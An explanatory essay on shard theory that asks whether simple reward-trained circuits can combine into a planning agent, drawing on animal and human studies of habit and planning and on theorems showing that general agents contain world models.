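# Can many simple shards add up to a capable planner?

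## The claim that simple shards add up to a smart agent

Shard theory is a research programme about how minds that learn from reward come to have values. Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), set out its account of human values in a 2022 essay, which CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises. On their account, a person's values are many separate influences on decisions, which they call shards. Past rewards built up each shard, and each affects decisions only in certain circumstances. For example, a friend's smile sets off a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit the friend or to tell a joke. Pope and Turner work on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, and they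 expect artificial neural networks that learn from reward to develop shards too.

The smallest shards are close to reflexes, but people can compare job offers and work out how to cross a city during a strike. If a mind consists of shards, this ability has to come from the shards or from something that develops alongside them. Shard theorists have explained this in different ways. A mind can plan well without pursuing one consistent set of aims. For example, someone can competently plan a diet in the morning and a trip to the bakery at noon.

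### Reward, the cortex and a baby with a juice pouch

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, sometimes receives a reward, and changes so that the computations behind the rewarded action become more likely to run again. An AI learner is usually a neural network, a large web of simple numerical units, and learning changes the strengths of the connections between them. The result is a policy, the complete mapping from what the agent has observed to what it does. The agent may compute this mapping with heuristics, rules of thumb that map a recognised situation to a response without working out consequences, as when a driver brakes at a red light. Or it may plan, which means forming possible courses of action, predicting their results, and choosing by evaluating those results.

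Shard theorists apply this picture to the brain. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, plays a large part in perception, language and deliberate thought, and the subcortex lies beneath it. *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview by David Udell of the research group Team Shard, treats the subcortex as the source of reward and the neocortex as most of the network that reward trains. At birth, the subcortex already has reward circuits specified by the genome, including some that respond to sugar on the tongue. Udell says the neocortex starts out random, as do the movements it produces. Pope was more careful in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, saying that the genome does specify the cortex's structure at birth but that this specification stores little information about behaviour.

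Pope and Turner's running example is a baby who likes juice. Juice on the tongue sets off the sugar reward, which strengthens whatever the baby's brain was doing shortly before. After some repetitions, the baby has a rule to grab and drink juice that is in front of it. This rule is a typical subshard, a small component of a shard. It has a trigger, a response and a history of reward, but it doesn't refer to the future.

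Meanwhile the baby's brain is learning to predict what it will see, hear and feel next. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, because the correct answer comes from what the baby senses next rather than from a reward. By learning to predict, the brain builds a world model, which is information about what follows from an action in a given state. At some point the baby can represent that there is juice behind it. One day it happens to turn round and sees the juice, and the old grabbing rule runs. The reward strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing. From then on "the juice is behind me" is also a trigger, and it makes the baby turn round even though it can't see any juice.

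The baby next develops what Pope and Turner call proto-planning subshards. Their example is a rule that executes a certain motor command if the world model predicts that the command will bring a juice pouch into view. The rule still pairs a trigger with a response, but the trigger is now a prediction of what the action would do rather than a sight or a location. A baby with many such rules, each for a different motor command, has something like a planner that looks one move ahead. Pope and Turner think that a crude planning algorithm develops from these rules, since they bring reward and predictive learning has already built most of the machinery. They also expect reward to train away dithering, as when the baby turns towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then towards the juice again.

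By the end, the baby has a juice shard, made up of all the circuits that juice rewards strengthened. The shard pushes the baby's decisions towards juice in situations like those where juice was available before.

The story is plausible as far as the one-step rules, but it explains little beyond them. Pope and Turner write, "Somehow, the plan has to be coherent." That "somehow" stands in for an explanation of how the agent puts several actions in sequence, keeps the sequence in mind while predicting where it leads, and compares it with another.

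### Udell's argument from size

Udell uses a lollipop to describe the same kind of growth. The sight of a bright red disk comes to trigger reaching. If random crying brings the lollipop close enough to trigger the reach, reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching, and the two become links in a chain. Udell thinks typical shards are aggregates of many such links. Because shards are parts of one network, they can share feature detectors, the circuits that recognise things such as disks or faces. If they shared all their detectors, a single world model would feed every shard, whereas with no shared detectors each shard would have its own world model, which would guide behaviour only once that shard had become active.

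In *Shard Theory*, Udell writes that subshards and small shards are "potentially quite stupid". A minimal shard is a circuit that fires on a particular input and puts out a rote sequence of behaviour just good enough to earn more reward. Such a circuit "will not be well modeled as an intelligent planner". But Udell argues that "large shards can get quite smart", because all your shards together make up "all of (or most of?)" your neocortex. A wiki entry by Udell and Noosphere89 makes a similar claim about artificial networks from a weaker premise. It says that shards make up only an "appreciable fraction" of a network, but that large networks can still have quite intelligent shards in them.

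Udell does not spell out the steps between the stupid small shard and the smart large one. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. A small shard does not plan. It maps a trigger to a response.
2. Shards chain together and can share feature detectors.
3. Together, shards make up all or most of the learned neocortex.
4. A creature with such a neocortex plans.
5. Therefore shards, in sufficient number and suitably connected, can make up a planner.

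The conclusion follows only if planning happens in the part of the brain made up of shards. If shards make up most of the neocortex but not all of it, the rest could be the part that plans. Udell's question mark after "most of" therefore weakens the inference, and the wiki entry's phrase "appreciable fraction" weakens it further.

Udell's own conclusion is also stronger than the reconstructed one. He says that large shards can get smart, which doesn't follow from all the shards being smart together. A shard might take up a tenth of a very clever cortex and consist only of a vast stock of responses to faces and voices. The argument needs a further step from being large to being able to plan. The closest the overview comes is its remark that an adult's shards have richer world models, a wider range of triggers and more complex behaviours than a baby's. Richer world models help, since a planner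 has to predict, but something can predict without choosing anything, as a weather map does.

### How much of this is true by definition

If "shard" means any circuit produced by learning, then everything learned in the neocortex is made of shards. People plan using mostly learned circuits, so shards plan. Reaching this conclusion requires no study of the brain, and no finding about the brain could refute it. A person's shards would together be exactly as intelligent as the person, because "shards" would just be another name for the person.

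The same reasoning applies to machines. One commenter on Udell's post asked whether shard theory could decompose a modern processor. In a loose sense it could, since a logic gate gives a fixed response to its present input, and a chess program runs entirely on gates and stored bits. So gates can add up to a chess player, but knowing this doesn't explain how the program picks a move.

Under a stricter definition, the premise that shards fill the neocortex becomes a factual claim, and a doubtful one. Suppose a shard is a circuit that was strengthened by similar past rewards and that pushes decisions a certain way when its context occurs. Much of the neocortex doesn't obviously fit that definition. In the AXRP interview, Pope said that most cognition, in both people and deep learning systems, comes from learning to predict, with a little reinforcement learning on top to direct it. If he is right,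 prediction shaped most of the circuits in the cortex, including the world model, and reward mostly steered circuits that already existed. Udell partly allows for this. He suspects that some self-supervised loop trains all the brain's computations, and he describes a fully shared world model as an input to the shards. But an input to the shards is not itself a shard, and counting it as part of them rescues the claim only by moving back towards the loose definition, under which the claim was never in doubt.

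The remaining question is whether a mind that plans is still recognisably organised as a collection of shards. It would be if an investigator could find distinct parts, each active in its own contexts and pushing towards the kind of thing that once brought reward, and could predict the mind's decisions from those parts. If learning had instead merged the shards into one general procedure that runs the same way whatever the subject, with a few of the old triggers left as quirks, the mind would no longer fit that description.

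Another comment under Udell's post cites experiments in which people obey cruel orders from a man in a lab coat, though nobody expects them to obey a chihuahua. The shard theorist's explanation is that people were rewarded in the past for deferring in the presence of figures like him, so his presence activates circuits that the dog's does not. This is a testable claim about when a push arises, but it leaves open whether the person who feels the push then deliberates, and by what means. The division into separate pushes is also open to doubt. Beren Millidge, in *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022), accepts that networks can store behaviours that worked before, but asks why the store should split into distinct shards.

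### Where the planning happens

Writers on shard theory have given three accounts of where planning happens: inside single large shards, across the whole collection, though no single shard plans, or in a planner that the brain learns alongside the shards.

Udell says that by adulthood, individual shards are themselves "intelligent enough to scheme" at one another. His example is someone who turns down an offer from a top law school for fear of becoming more of an egotist. The egotistical shard would collect a lot of reward there and grow, so the other shards steer the person away from the school while they still can. This requires a lot of foresight from a circuit, since the other shards would need to represent the school, the egotistical shard, and how several years of future rewards would change the balance between them. Thomas Kwa's definition in *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment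 plan* allows for something similar. He defines a shard as a contextually activated circuit responsible for some behaviours, and says shards can perform powerful optimisation that steers the world in certain directions.

If large shards do plan, that would explain how one person can pursue several incompatible goals intelligently. But each large shard would then need its own machinery for generating and comparing plans, which seems wasteful in a network whose parts can share circuits. If the shards instead share that machinery, as they share feature detectors, it is misleading to say that any one of them plans, because each only uses a shared planner.

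A commenter under the same post proposes that a collection of shards plans even though no single shard does. Several distinct shards arise through ordinary reward. None is an optimiser, a system that looks for options that score well by some standard, but together they form one. The commenter imagines one shard that contains a bit of world model because it controlled crawling round a room in infancy, and another that can search because it found the right words when the child was learning to speak. At some point both are active at once, and the combination leads to reward, which strengthens the habit of activating them together. The shards mostly don't bargain with each other, since none can think strategically. The resulting optimiser pursues thousands of accidental stand-ins for reward, which it inherits from the shards.

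The commenter offers the crawling and the word-finding as guesses ("Or something, I'm not a neuroscientist") and adds two variants. Shards might have no sharp boundaries, and the brain's architecture might let learning move smoothly towards an optimiser. Or shards might never combine into an optimiser by themselves, but reward might also strengthen a general tendency to coherence that makes the behaviour look like an agent's. An agent that worked in any of these ways would turn down the law school, just as Udell's scheming shards do, because almost any planner with aims has a reason to keep them from changing. A changed self would not pursue them. This objection seems correct. The refusal is some evidence that people look ahead and care about what they will become, but it is not evidence either way about whether the looking ahead happens inside a shard.

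The Effective Altruism Forum essay *social agency* similarly describes planning ahead and weighing decisions as applying learned patterns one after another, according to how strongly the current mental context activates each. If planning works this way, simple triggered parts can make up a planner, but they have to be compatible. A circuit that searches through words can search through routes across a room only if it can take routes as input and the circuit that represents the room supplies them in a usable form. The comment relies on luck and later reward to make the parts compatible.

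Pope and Turner's essay suggests that there is a planner in addition to the shards. They write that shards are not full subagents and estimate that most of them optimise only in the way a bacterium or a thermostat does. In the juice story, the baby ends up with a planner, and the juice shard makes the baby more likely to carry out plans that its world model connects with juice. Pope and Turner compare this influence to a bid. In an interview a year later, Pope describes two ways such influences could work. Values bias which plans come to mind, and they rank plans once there are several to compare. As an example of the first, a person wondering how to get someone's mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her out, but not of an explosion, which would also get her out. Pope adds a refinement in which the ranking process repeatedly nudges a half-formed plan in the preferred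 direction.

A shard as simple as a thermostat could influence planning by making one idea more available than another, or by raising the score of a plan that the brain has already produced. The planner and the world model do the hard part, which is producing the plan and predicting where it leads.

The planner counts as a shard on the loose definition, because it grew out of rules that reward strengthened. It is hard to classify on the stricter definition, because juice, company and toys have all contributed to it, it is useful in nearly every context, and it doesn't push towards anything in particular by itself. The most natural description is weaker than Udell's claim and more believable: simple reward-trained rules produced a planner over the course of development, and the shards that carry the person's values now supply it with aims and suggestions.

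The three views imply different effects of damage. If large shards each plan for themselves, removing the juice shard removes both its aims and the machinery that served them. If shards plan jointly, losing the circuit for word-finding could disrupt plans about juice, friends and careers. If the planner is separate, losing the juice shard would change what the agent plans for but not its ability to plan.

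### Ngo's complaint and Turner's reply

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI, thinks shard theorists have passed over the most interesting part of their subject. He complained that shard theory is "not a theory, or even a hypothesis", and that its literal content mostly restates what many machine learning researchers assume by default, that neural networks are sets of heuristics. In the better version he proposes, heuristics combine into larger units, which combine again and become more goal-directed at each level, until some can be called agents. He points out that the idea is old and that Marvin Minsky described intelligence this way in *The Society of Mind*. As an example, Ngo suggests that ordinary concerns, such as caring about other people's welfare, can aggregate into a thoroughly utilitarian part of a person, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone's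 welfare.

Ngo is annoyed by the word "just" in Pope and Turner's statement that shards are just collections of subshards. He suspects that they neglected to ask how rational agents emerge from collections of shards because they were so determined to rebut the picture of the mind as a perfectly rational agent that maximises expected utility.

Another participant in the discussion liked shard theory better but found the same gap in it. The theory starts with rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to the diamond" and ends with competing shards that have their own beliefs and desires and even negotiate, but the commenter saw no explanation of how one becomes the other. How a bag of heuristics could turn into a rational agent was already a mystery, and the theory seemed to this commenter to repeat it on a smaller scale inside the head. The criticism applies directly to Udell's scheming shards.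 It is weaker against Pope and Turner, whose shards mostly stay simple, but they still have to explain the planner.

Turner replied that he had not ignored the question and had once written about it in some detail. He also rejected the comparison with the default view. He had always taken "assume heuristics" to mean an ensemble of shallow statistical functions, whereas shard theory concerns heuristics that chain and interlock until they gradually produce intelligence, and the order in which they form. He conceded the main point, that there was a substantial gap. He had got stuck and burned out before getting past the introductory material. He had come to think it was more urgent to find out whether real networks develop several situational shards at all, so he turned to experiments. He was also working on pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program, for how a mind made of shards might plan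 reflectively.

Turner's distinction between a heap of unconnected rules and a set of rules that feed one another is fair, since only the second has much prospect of planning. But the word "interlock" doesn't explain how the rules work together. The juice story gives one example, a rule that waits for a forecast and then acts, but this covers only a single step into the future. A later discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, reconsidered the theory in light of language models that write out their reasoning before they act. One reply called it "dangerously incomplete" and a better theory of animals than of the motives of adult humans. That is harsh, but it fits the current account, which explains fairly well how a baby comes to turn around for its juice but barely explains how an adult compares two careers.

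## What counts as planning, and how to test for it

An adult who compares two careers imagines taking each job, predicts roughly what life in it would be like, and lets the comparison settle the choice. This fits the earlier definition of planning, which a formula can make more exact. Write C for the set of candidate courses of action, M(s, c) for the result that the agent's world model predicts if it follows candidate c from its present state s, and V for the score it gives to a result. A perfect planner picks

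c* = argmax V(M(s, c)), over all c in C,

which is the candidate whose predicted result scores best.

Real planners fall well short of this. They consider three options out of thousands, predict badly, and stop at the first option that looks good enough. They still count as planners if a worse forecast for the chosen option would have led them to choose something else. This dependence of choice on prediction has to hold inside the agent at the time of the decision. A record of good results isn't enough to show planning, because habits have such records too.

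Planning doesn't need words or awareness. Strictly, it doesn't need search either, if search means generating and comparing candidates step by step, because a circuit could predict and score four possible moves at once. This becomes impractical when the agent looks far ahead, since five possible actions at each step give nearly ten million different ten-step sequences. Each proto-planning rule in Pope and Turner's juice story has only one candidate and nothing to compare it with, but a set of them meets the definition of planning for one step if the agent follows the command with the most promising forecast.

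### Same turn, different causes

Suppose a courier going from the station to the hospital turns left at a corner. Several quite different processes could have produced that turn.

The courier may have a rule to turn left at blue signs, which is a reflex. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) describes the reflex agent as the simplest design in AI, a set of if-then rules that acts in real time without planning or modelling the world. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats the standard criticism that such agents cannot adapt because they can act only in situations someone considered beforehand. This criticism fits hand-written rules better than learned ones, because a trained network also responds to situations nobody foresaw, often sensibly.

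Or the courier may carry a booklet that lists the best turn for every corner and every destination. The philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In his thought experiment, programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour of typing. When someone types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. There are far too many conversations for anyone to build this machine, but it would talk as well as a person for an hour, and Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it. The same goes for planning. If a grandmaster wrote down a move for every chess position, anyone could play like a grandmaster by following the book, but all the planning would have happened before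 the game.

After ten years in the job, the courier may simply know which way to turn, even at an unfamiliar corner that resembles familiar ones. Beren Millidge calls this amortised optimisation and contrasts it with direct optimisation. A direct optimiser works out an answer for the current situation, as a chess program does when it searches a tree of possible moves. With more time, the program can search further. An amortised optimiser uses a function, learned in advance from many problems and their solutions, to go straight from a new problem to an answer. Training takes a lot of computation, but it is called "amortised" because that computation is spread over every later use. How well the function handles an unusual problem depends on how well it generalises from the training examples.

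Finally, the courier may trace a few routes on a map and pick the shortest, which is explicit search. Search often works together with trained intuition. The Go program AlphaGo used a trained network to suggest promising moves and then searched from those moves. People act on autopilot in familiar tasks but can plan when a task is new and they have the energy.

Millidge sees shard theory as mainly describing amortised agents, which repeat and extend what brought reward in training instead of working out afresh what would bring the most. That seems right for small shards, but an amortised function could itself contain a planner. If a problem is hard enough, a network's best way to give the right answer may be to solve it, and training would then favour circuits that do so. Millidge accepts that this is possible. We therefore can't tell whether a network plans when it acts just from knowing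 that reward shaped it in advance.

"Planning" can therefore describe either behaviour or a mechanism. In the behavioural sense, an agent plans if its actions are well chosen given their consequences, in a wide range of circumstances that includes new ones. In the mechanistic sense, it plans if it picks actions by the process defined above. The booklet plans only in the behavioural sense, and only within the town it covers. Shard theory needs to explain the mechanism, because everyone agrees that people behave like planners and the dispute is over whether parts that each map a trigger to a response can carry out the process.

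### From behaviour to structure

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He suggested that a giant lookup table, an apparent counterexample, might not be one, since perhaps only an agent could produce a table that good. His longer version of the conjecture allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program itself, its causal history, or the process that brought it to someone's attention.

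This makes the conjecture easier to believe, but less useful for understanding shards. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions and training strengthens the ones that work, so even the most reflexive shard came from something like a search. That doesn't establish whether the mind now contains a planner.

Alex Altair led a team of six that worked on the question in 2024 at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, and set out a framework for it in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. Altair's working hypothesis is that an agent has a world model, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes, and a representation of values for choosing among those outcomes. This nearly matches the definition of planning above. The framework takes a large class of policies, runs each in a varied class of environments, and discards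 those that perform badly. Altair hopes to show that the remaining policies must have at least a certain degree of agent structure, which one could calculate from their performance, program length and how long they ran.

Lookup tables would pass a test of performance alone, so Altair suggests two ways to rule them out. One is to limit the length of the policy's description, since a table needs a row for every sequence of observations and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time. The other is to require good performance in a larger class of environments, where a finite table would not have enough rows. *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* defines a lookup-table policy as a finite list of inputs and actions, plus one default action for every input not on the list. Under this definition, the second method should work because the policy does the same thing in every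 situation its list doesn't cover.

Neither method clearly rules out a compact set of good heuristics. Altair gives the example of a maze without loops, which anyone can solve by keeping to the left-hand wall. This rule works in every such maze and involves no planning, and because it is very short, a limit on length favours it. Ruling out such heuristics requires environments so varied that no short list of tricks covers them all, and nobody has shown how varied that is. Altair says the problem is not yet even a conjecture, because most of its terms lack definitions.

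Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, a page by Altair's research group, points out that it would be useful to learn whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, whichever the answer is. If it does, observers can put a bound on how agentic a system is without examining its internals. If it doesn't, some systems could perform reliably in many environments without containing a planner, and Dovetail expects those to be less dangerous. A large collection of shards that never combined into a planner would be one such system.

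### Making the reward worthless

Rats cannot report whether they are planning, so psychologists faced a practical version of this problem much earlier. They developed tests that change one fact about the world and check whether the animal's behaviour adjusts before it has had time to learn a new habit.

One of these tests is devaluation, in which the experimenter makes the reward worthless. Adams reported a classic example in *Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation* (1982). Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets, with some making 100 rewarded presses and others 500. Adams then took the lever away and gave some rats pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, so they came to reject the pellets. Control rats received pellets and injections at separate times. Finally, Adams returned the lever, but pressing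 it no longer produced pellets.

If pellets had still arrived during the test, a rat could have learned directly that pressing now led to something nasty. Because none arrived, it could respond to the pellets' change in value only by connecting two things it had learned separately, that the lever gives pellets and that pellets are bad. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses did this, and pressed less than the controls. Rats that had made 500 rewarded presses pressed about as much as the controls, although they no longer wanted the pellets.

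So the same action in the same species can come from a process that takes account of the outcome or from one that doesn't, and practice moves it from the first to the second. The overtrained rats fit the idea of a small shard very well. Rewards had strengthened their response to the sight of the lever, and they kept responding even when the reward had lost its value.

The rats that stopped pressing are harder to interpret. They might have predicted the result of pressing and rejected it, which would be a plan one step long. Or the lever might have reminded them of pellets, and the reminder triggered disgust that suppressed pressing without any comparison of alternatives. The test shows whether behaviour depends on the outcome's current value, but it provides little evidence about how far ahead the animal looks.

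### Changing the route

Another test changes the route to the reward. After hearing on the radio that the bridge is closed, a courier who plans takes another road straight away, while one who acts from habit still drives to the bridge. The first trip after the news is the one that matters, because given enough trips both couriers will end up on the new road.

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the two-step task, which tests whether people use knowledge of which choices lead where. The player first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and otherwise to a blue one. B usually leads to the blue screen. On each screen the player chooses between two more symbols, each of which pays money with a probability that drifts slowly over the session.

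Trials that take the unusual route help distinguish habit learners from planners. Suppose a player chooses A, lands on the blue screen against the odds, and wins. A simple habit learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because a reward followed A. A planner reasons that the blue screen is worth visiting and that B is the better way to get there, so it switches to B. After a win by the usual route, both would stay with A. Researchers can therefore test whether players' tendency to repeat their first choice depends only on the reward or also on the route that led to it. Daw, Gershman and colleagues found that people showed a mixture of the two patterns.

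For some years, sensitivity to the route seemed a good sign of planning. Akam, Costa and Dayan weakened that inference in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015). They simulated learners that never consult a model of the task when they choose, but can respond to more than the two symbols in front of them. One of these learners treats the end of the previous trial as a cue. In a simplified version of the task it has only four cues to deal with, a win or a loss on the pink or the blue screen, and ordinary reward teaches it a response to each one:

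- after a win on blue, choose B;
- after a loss on blue, choose A;
- after a win on pink, choose A;
- after a loss on pink, choose B.

These rules depend on where the win happened, not on which symbol the learner chose before it. After winning on blue by an unusual route, the learner switches to B, as a planner would. Its choices show the pattern that researchers had taken as evidence of planning, but it makes no prediction when it chooses and doesn't compare outcomes.

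Akam, Costa and Dayan also simulated a learner that uses recent wins to work out which screen is currently good, and has a separate habit for each case. This strategy suits versions of the task in which the good screen changes from time to time. They were particularly worried about animals, which often need thousands of trials to learn the task and so have time to acquire such habits.

The four rules count as shards because each has a trigger, a response and a history of reward. They differ from "if juice is in front of me, grab it" only in that their triggers are memories. A collection of shards can therefore look like a planner in a familiar task just by having triggers that contain the right information.

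An experimenter can still tell them apart by changing something the rules depend on. Suppose A starts to lead mostly to blue, and the experimenter shows this to the player without giving any rewards. A planner can use the new information on its next choice, but the four rules stay the same until new rewards retrain them. If the original training included similar reversals, however, the learner could have rules for those too. A behavioural test therefore works only to the extent that the change is new to the agent, so the experimenter has to know what the agent has met before.

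### Allowing more time to think

Another test is to give the agent more time without changing its environment. A chess program that searches through moves can look further ahead in a minute than in a second, and usually plays better as a result. A lookup table returns the same move however long it is given, and so does a trained network that passes its input once through a fixed series of layers. If an agent chooses better with more time, and receives no new information or training in the meantime, it must be doing some useful computation in that time.

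That work may not be planning. A player who stares at the board for longer may just notice a threatened bishop, and a network that runs repeatedly may represent the present position more accurately without considering any future one. The test can also miss planners, since a person who plans two moves ahead and then stops will gain nothing from another hour. Improvement is better evidence of planning when it is largest on problems that need foresight, such as giving up a piece now to win the game ten moves later, because a clearer picture of the present would help less with those.

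### What competence proves about a world model

These tests all look for the planning process, whereas a mathematical approach starts from competence and derives what the agent must have learned. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals with many steps must have learned how its environment works. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent is built or trained.

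Their environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability, written P. The agent can reach any state from any other, always has at least two actions available, and can see which state it is in.

The goals are built from simple subgoals such as being in a certain state now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can combine subgoals in sequence and offer alternatives joined by "or". The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. Their agents are goal-conditioned, meaning the policy takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. In the main proof the policy is deterministic, so the same inputs always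 produce the same action.

The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. For every goal of depth n or less,

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best achievable chance of success.

With δ = 0.1, an agent has to succeed at least 45 per cent of the time on a goal that the best possible agent achieves half the time.

Theorem 1 states that anyone who has the policy can compute from it an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error no larger than

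|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose an action works half the time, so P = 0.5, and the agent has δ = 0.1. The top of the fraction is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. For n = 11, the bottom is 10 × 0.9 = 9, and the bound is √0.0556, or about 0.24. The estimate could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74, so the agent may have a poor model of the action. For n = 101, the bottom is 90 and the bound falls to about 0.07, so the estimate lies between roughly 0.43 and 0.57.

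Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it does so for all goals up to depth 10,001, the error bound for the same action is about 0.02. The bound is looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If P = 0.01, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem's conditions.

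### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose that pulling a lever sometimes produces juice, and an investigator wants to find the probability of juice that the agent's policy implies. The agent must press a red or blue button, then pull the lever 50 times. It meets the goal if it pressed red and gets juice at most k times, or if it pressed blue and gets juice more than k times. Its first press commits it to one of these alternatives.

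If juice comes with probability 0.7, the number of successes in 50 pulls follows a binomial distribution with a median of 35. A good agent presses blue when k is 20, because more than 20 successes are almost certain, and red when k is 45. As the investigator raises k from 0 to 50, the agent switches from blue to red at about 35, and 35/50 is 0.7. The investigator only needs to see the first press for each value of k, so the agent never has to pull the lever.

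An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong value of k, but δ limits the error. With δ = 0.1, the agent can choose the less likely alternative only if it is at least nine-tenths as likely as the other, which means a split of about 47 to 53 or closer. Deeper goals allow more pulls and so a more precise estimate. Each pull adds two subgoals, one for reaching the lever and pulling it and one for the outcome, and the button adds one to the total. A depth of 101 allows 50 pulls, while a depth of 11 allows only five.

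For each transition, the proof uses only a small set of goals like these, about as many as there are pulls. If an agent handles them well, its policy must contain information about that transition, however the agent behaves elsewhere.

Theorem 1 gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that none is possible for agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to reach its target immediately, but not how likely that action is to work. If every available action produces juice with the same probability, any choice is optimal whether that probability is 0.01 or 0.99, so an investigator can't recover the probability from the agent's choices.

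Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, then estimated the environment's transition probabilities from the agents' policies alone. The average error was 0.171 with the least experience and goals of depth 10, and 0.031 with the most experience and goals of depth 200 or more. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the condition in Theorem 1, but the average error still fell with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

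This is encouraging for the extraction method but has little bearing on shards. The agents in the experiment already had an explicit world model and planned with it. The investigators hid the model from their algorithm, which recovered it from the agents' behaviour. They did not show that a set of learned reactions acquires a world model as it becomes more competent. The theorem implies that such a set must acquire one if it satisfies the conditions, but not that training will ever make it satisfy them.

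### Containing a model without using it

A policy can contain information that the agent doesn't use to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. An extreme example, based on Block's machine, is a table that lists the best action for every combination of history and goal. This table is a goal-conditioned policy with δ = 0, so Theorem 1 applies to it. An investigator could look up the rows for the red and blue buttons, find where the listed action changes, and calculate how often the lever gives juice. The table therefore contains a world model in the theorem's sense, but it selects each action by finding a row, without predicting anything.

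*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that the term "world model" is still surprisingly ambiguous, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. A planner needs a model in a stronger sense. It has to be able to predict the result of an action it hasn't taken and let that prediction affect its choice.

Earlier theorems had a worse version of the same problem. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem about regulators, devices such as thermostats that keep conditions steady. They claimed that a regulator can do its job well only if it is a model of what it controls. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* explains that they proved only that an optimal regulator without needless randomness is equivalent to one that first reconstructs the system's state and then acts on that reconstruction. The regulator need not do any reconstructing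 itself. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that this theorem and a related one define "internal model" so loosely that the definition covers systems that use no such model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, accept that some systems perform tasks with apparently no model, and prove that an observer can still interpret a successful regulator as if it had beliefs.

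Under the older theorem, a regulator that always did the same thing could count as a model. Richens and colleagues' result recovers the environment's actual probabilities, which a policy that ignored its surroundings could not supply. Theirs is a much better theorem about what the agent has learned, but it does not distinguish a planner from a lookup table or an amortised policy that gives the same answers.

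### Agents that gamble or cannot see

Theorem 1 assumes an agent that never acts at random and always sees the state of the world, which excludes most animals and many trained networks. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

Random choice makes a policy harder to interpret. An agent that tossed a fair coin for every red-or-blue decision and carried out the chosen alternative perfectly would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, even though its choices would reveal nothing about the lever. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below one half, so the agent has to favour the better alternative whenever the two are far enough apart. An investigator can then still find roughly where the agent's preference changes.

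The extension to agents that cannot fully see their surroundings holds even if every state looks the same, so that the agent never knows where it is. Such an agent can wander at random until it reaches the lever and pulls it, which is certain to happen eventually because the goals have no deadline. Only the first button press takes intelligence, because the agent has to know how likely the juice is. Cifuentes points out that the result depends on describing goals in terms of the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve a goal without realising it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and everything looked the same, the agent could be optimal while knowing nothing about the probabilities. A penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

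These qualifications matter for brains. The sugar reward in the juice story depends on what the tongue detects, and a hungry baby can't wander forever. A real animal's goals are closer to the kind for which Cifuentes's theorem gives no guarantee. It would still be surprising if an animal could quickly achieve many distant goals with no information about its surroundings, but the theorem doesn't prove that it can't.

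Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to handle only simple goals with two alternatives, such as getting juice on r pulls in a row or failing to get it on t pulls in a row. The choice of a deterministic agent that always picks the better alternative shows whether P^r or (1 − P)^t is larger, and varying r and t narrows down P. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n, faster than the general bound in Theorem 1. An agent can therefore be much less general than Richens and colleagues first supposed and still necessarily contain a world model.

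### What this means for a collection of shards

If a mind made entirely of shards could achieve many deep goals, including ones it had never pursued before, then under the conditions of the theorems its circuits would have to hold accurate information about what its actions do. Rules that each chose the action with the best immediate result would not be enough. This supports one part of Udell's argument, that large shards come with richer world models, at least for the collection as a whole. The information could still be spread over thousands of triggers, with no single shard holding the whole model.

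The theorem also doesn't show that the collection plans. The shards might use the information to predict and compare, or they might be an enormous set of well-tuned reactions from which an outsider could work out the same probabilities. The theorem is compatible with all three accounts of where planning happens: inside large shards, across the collection, or in a separate planner.

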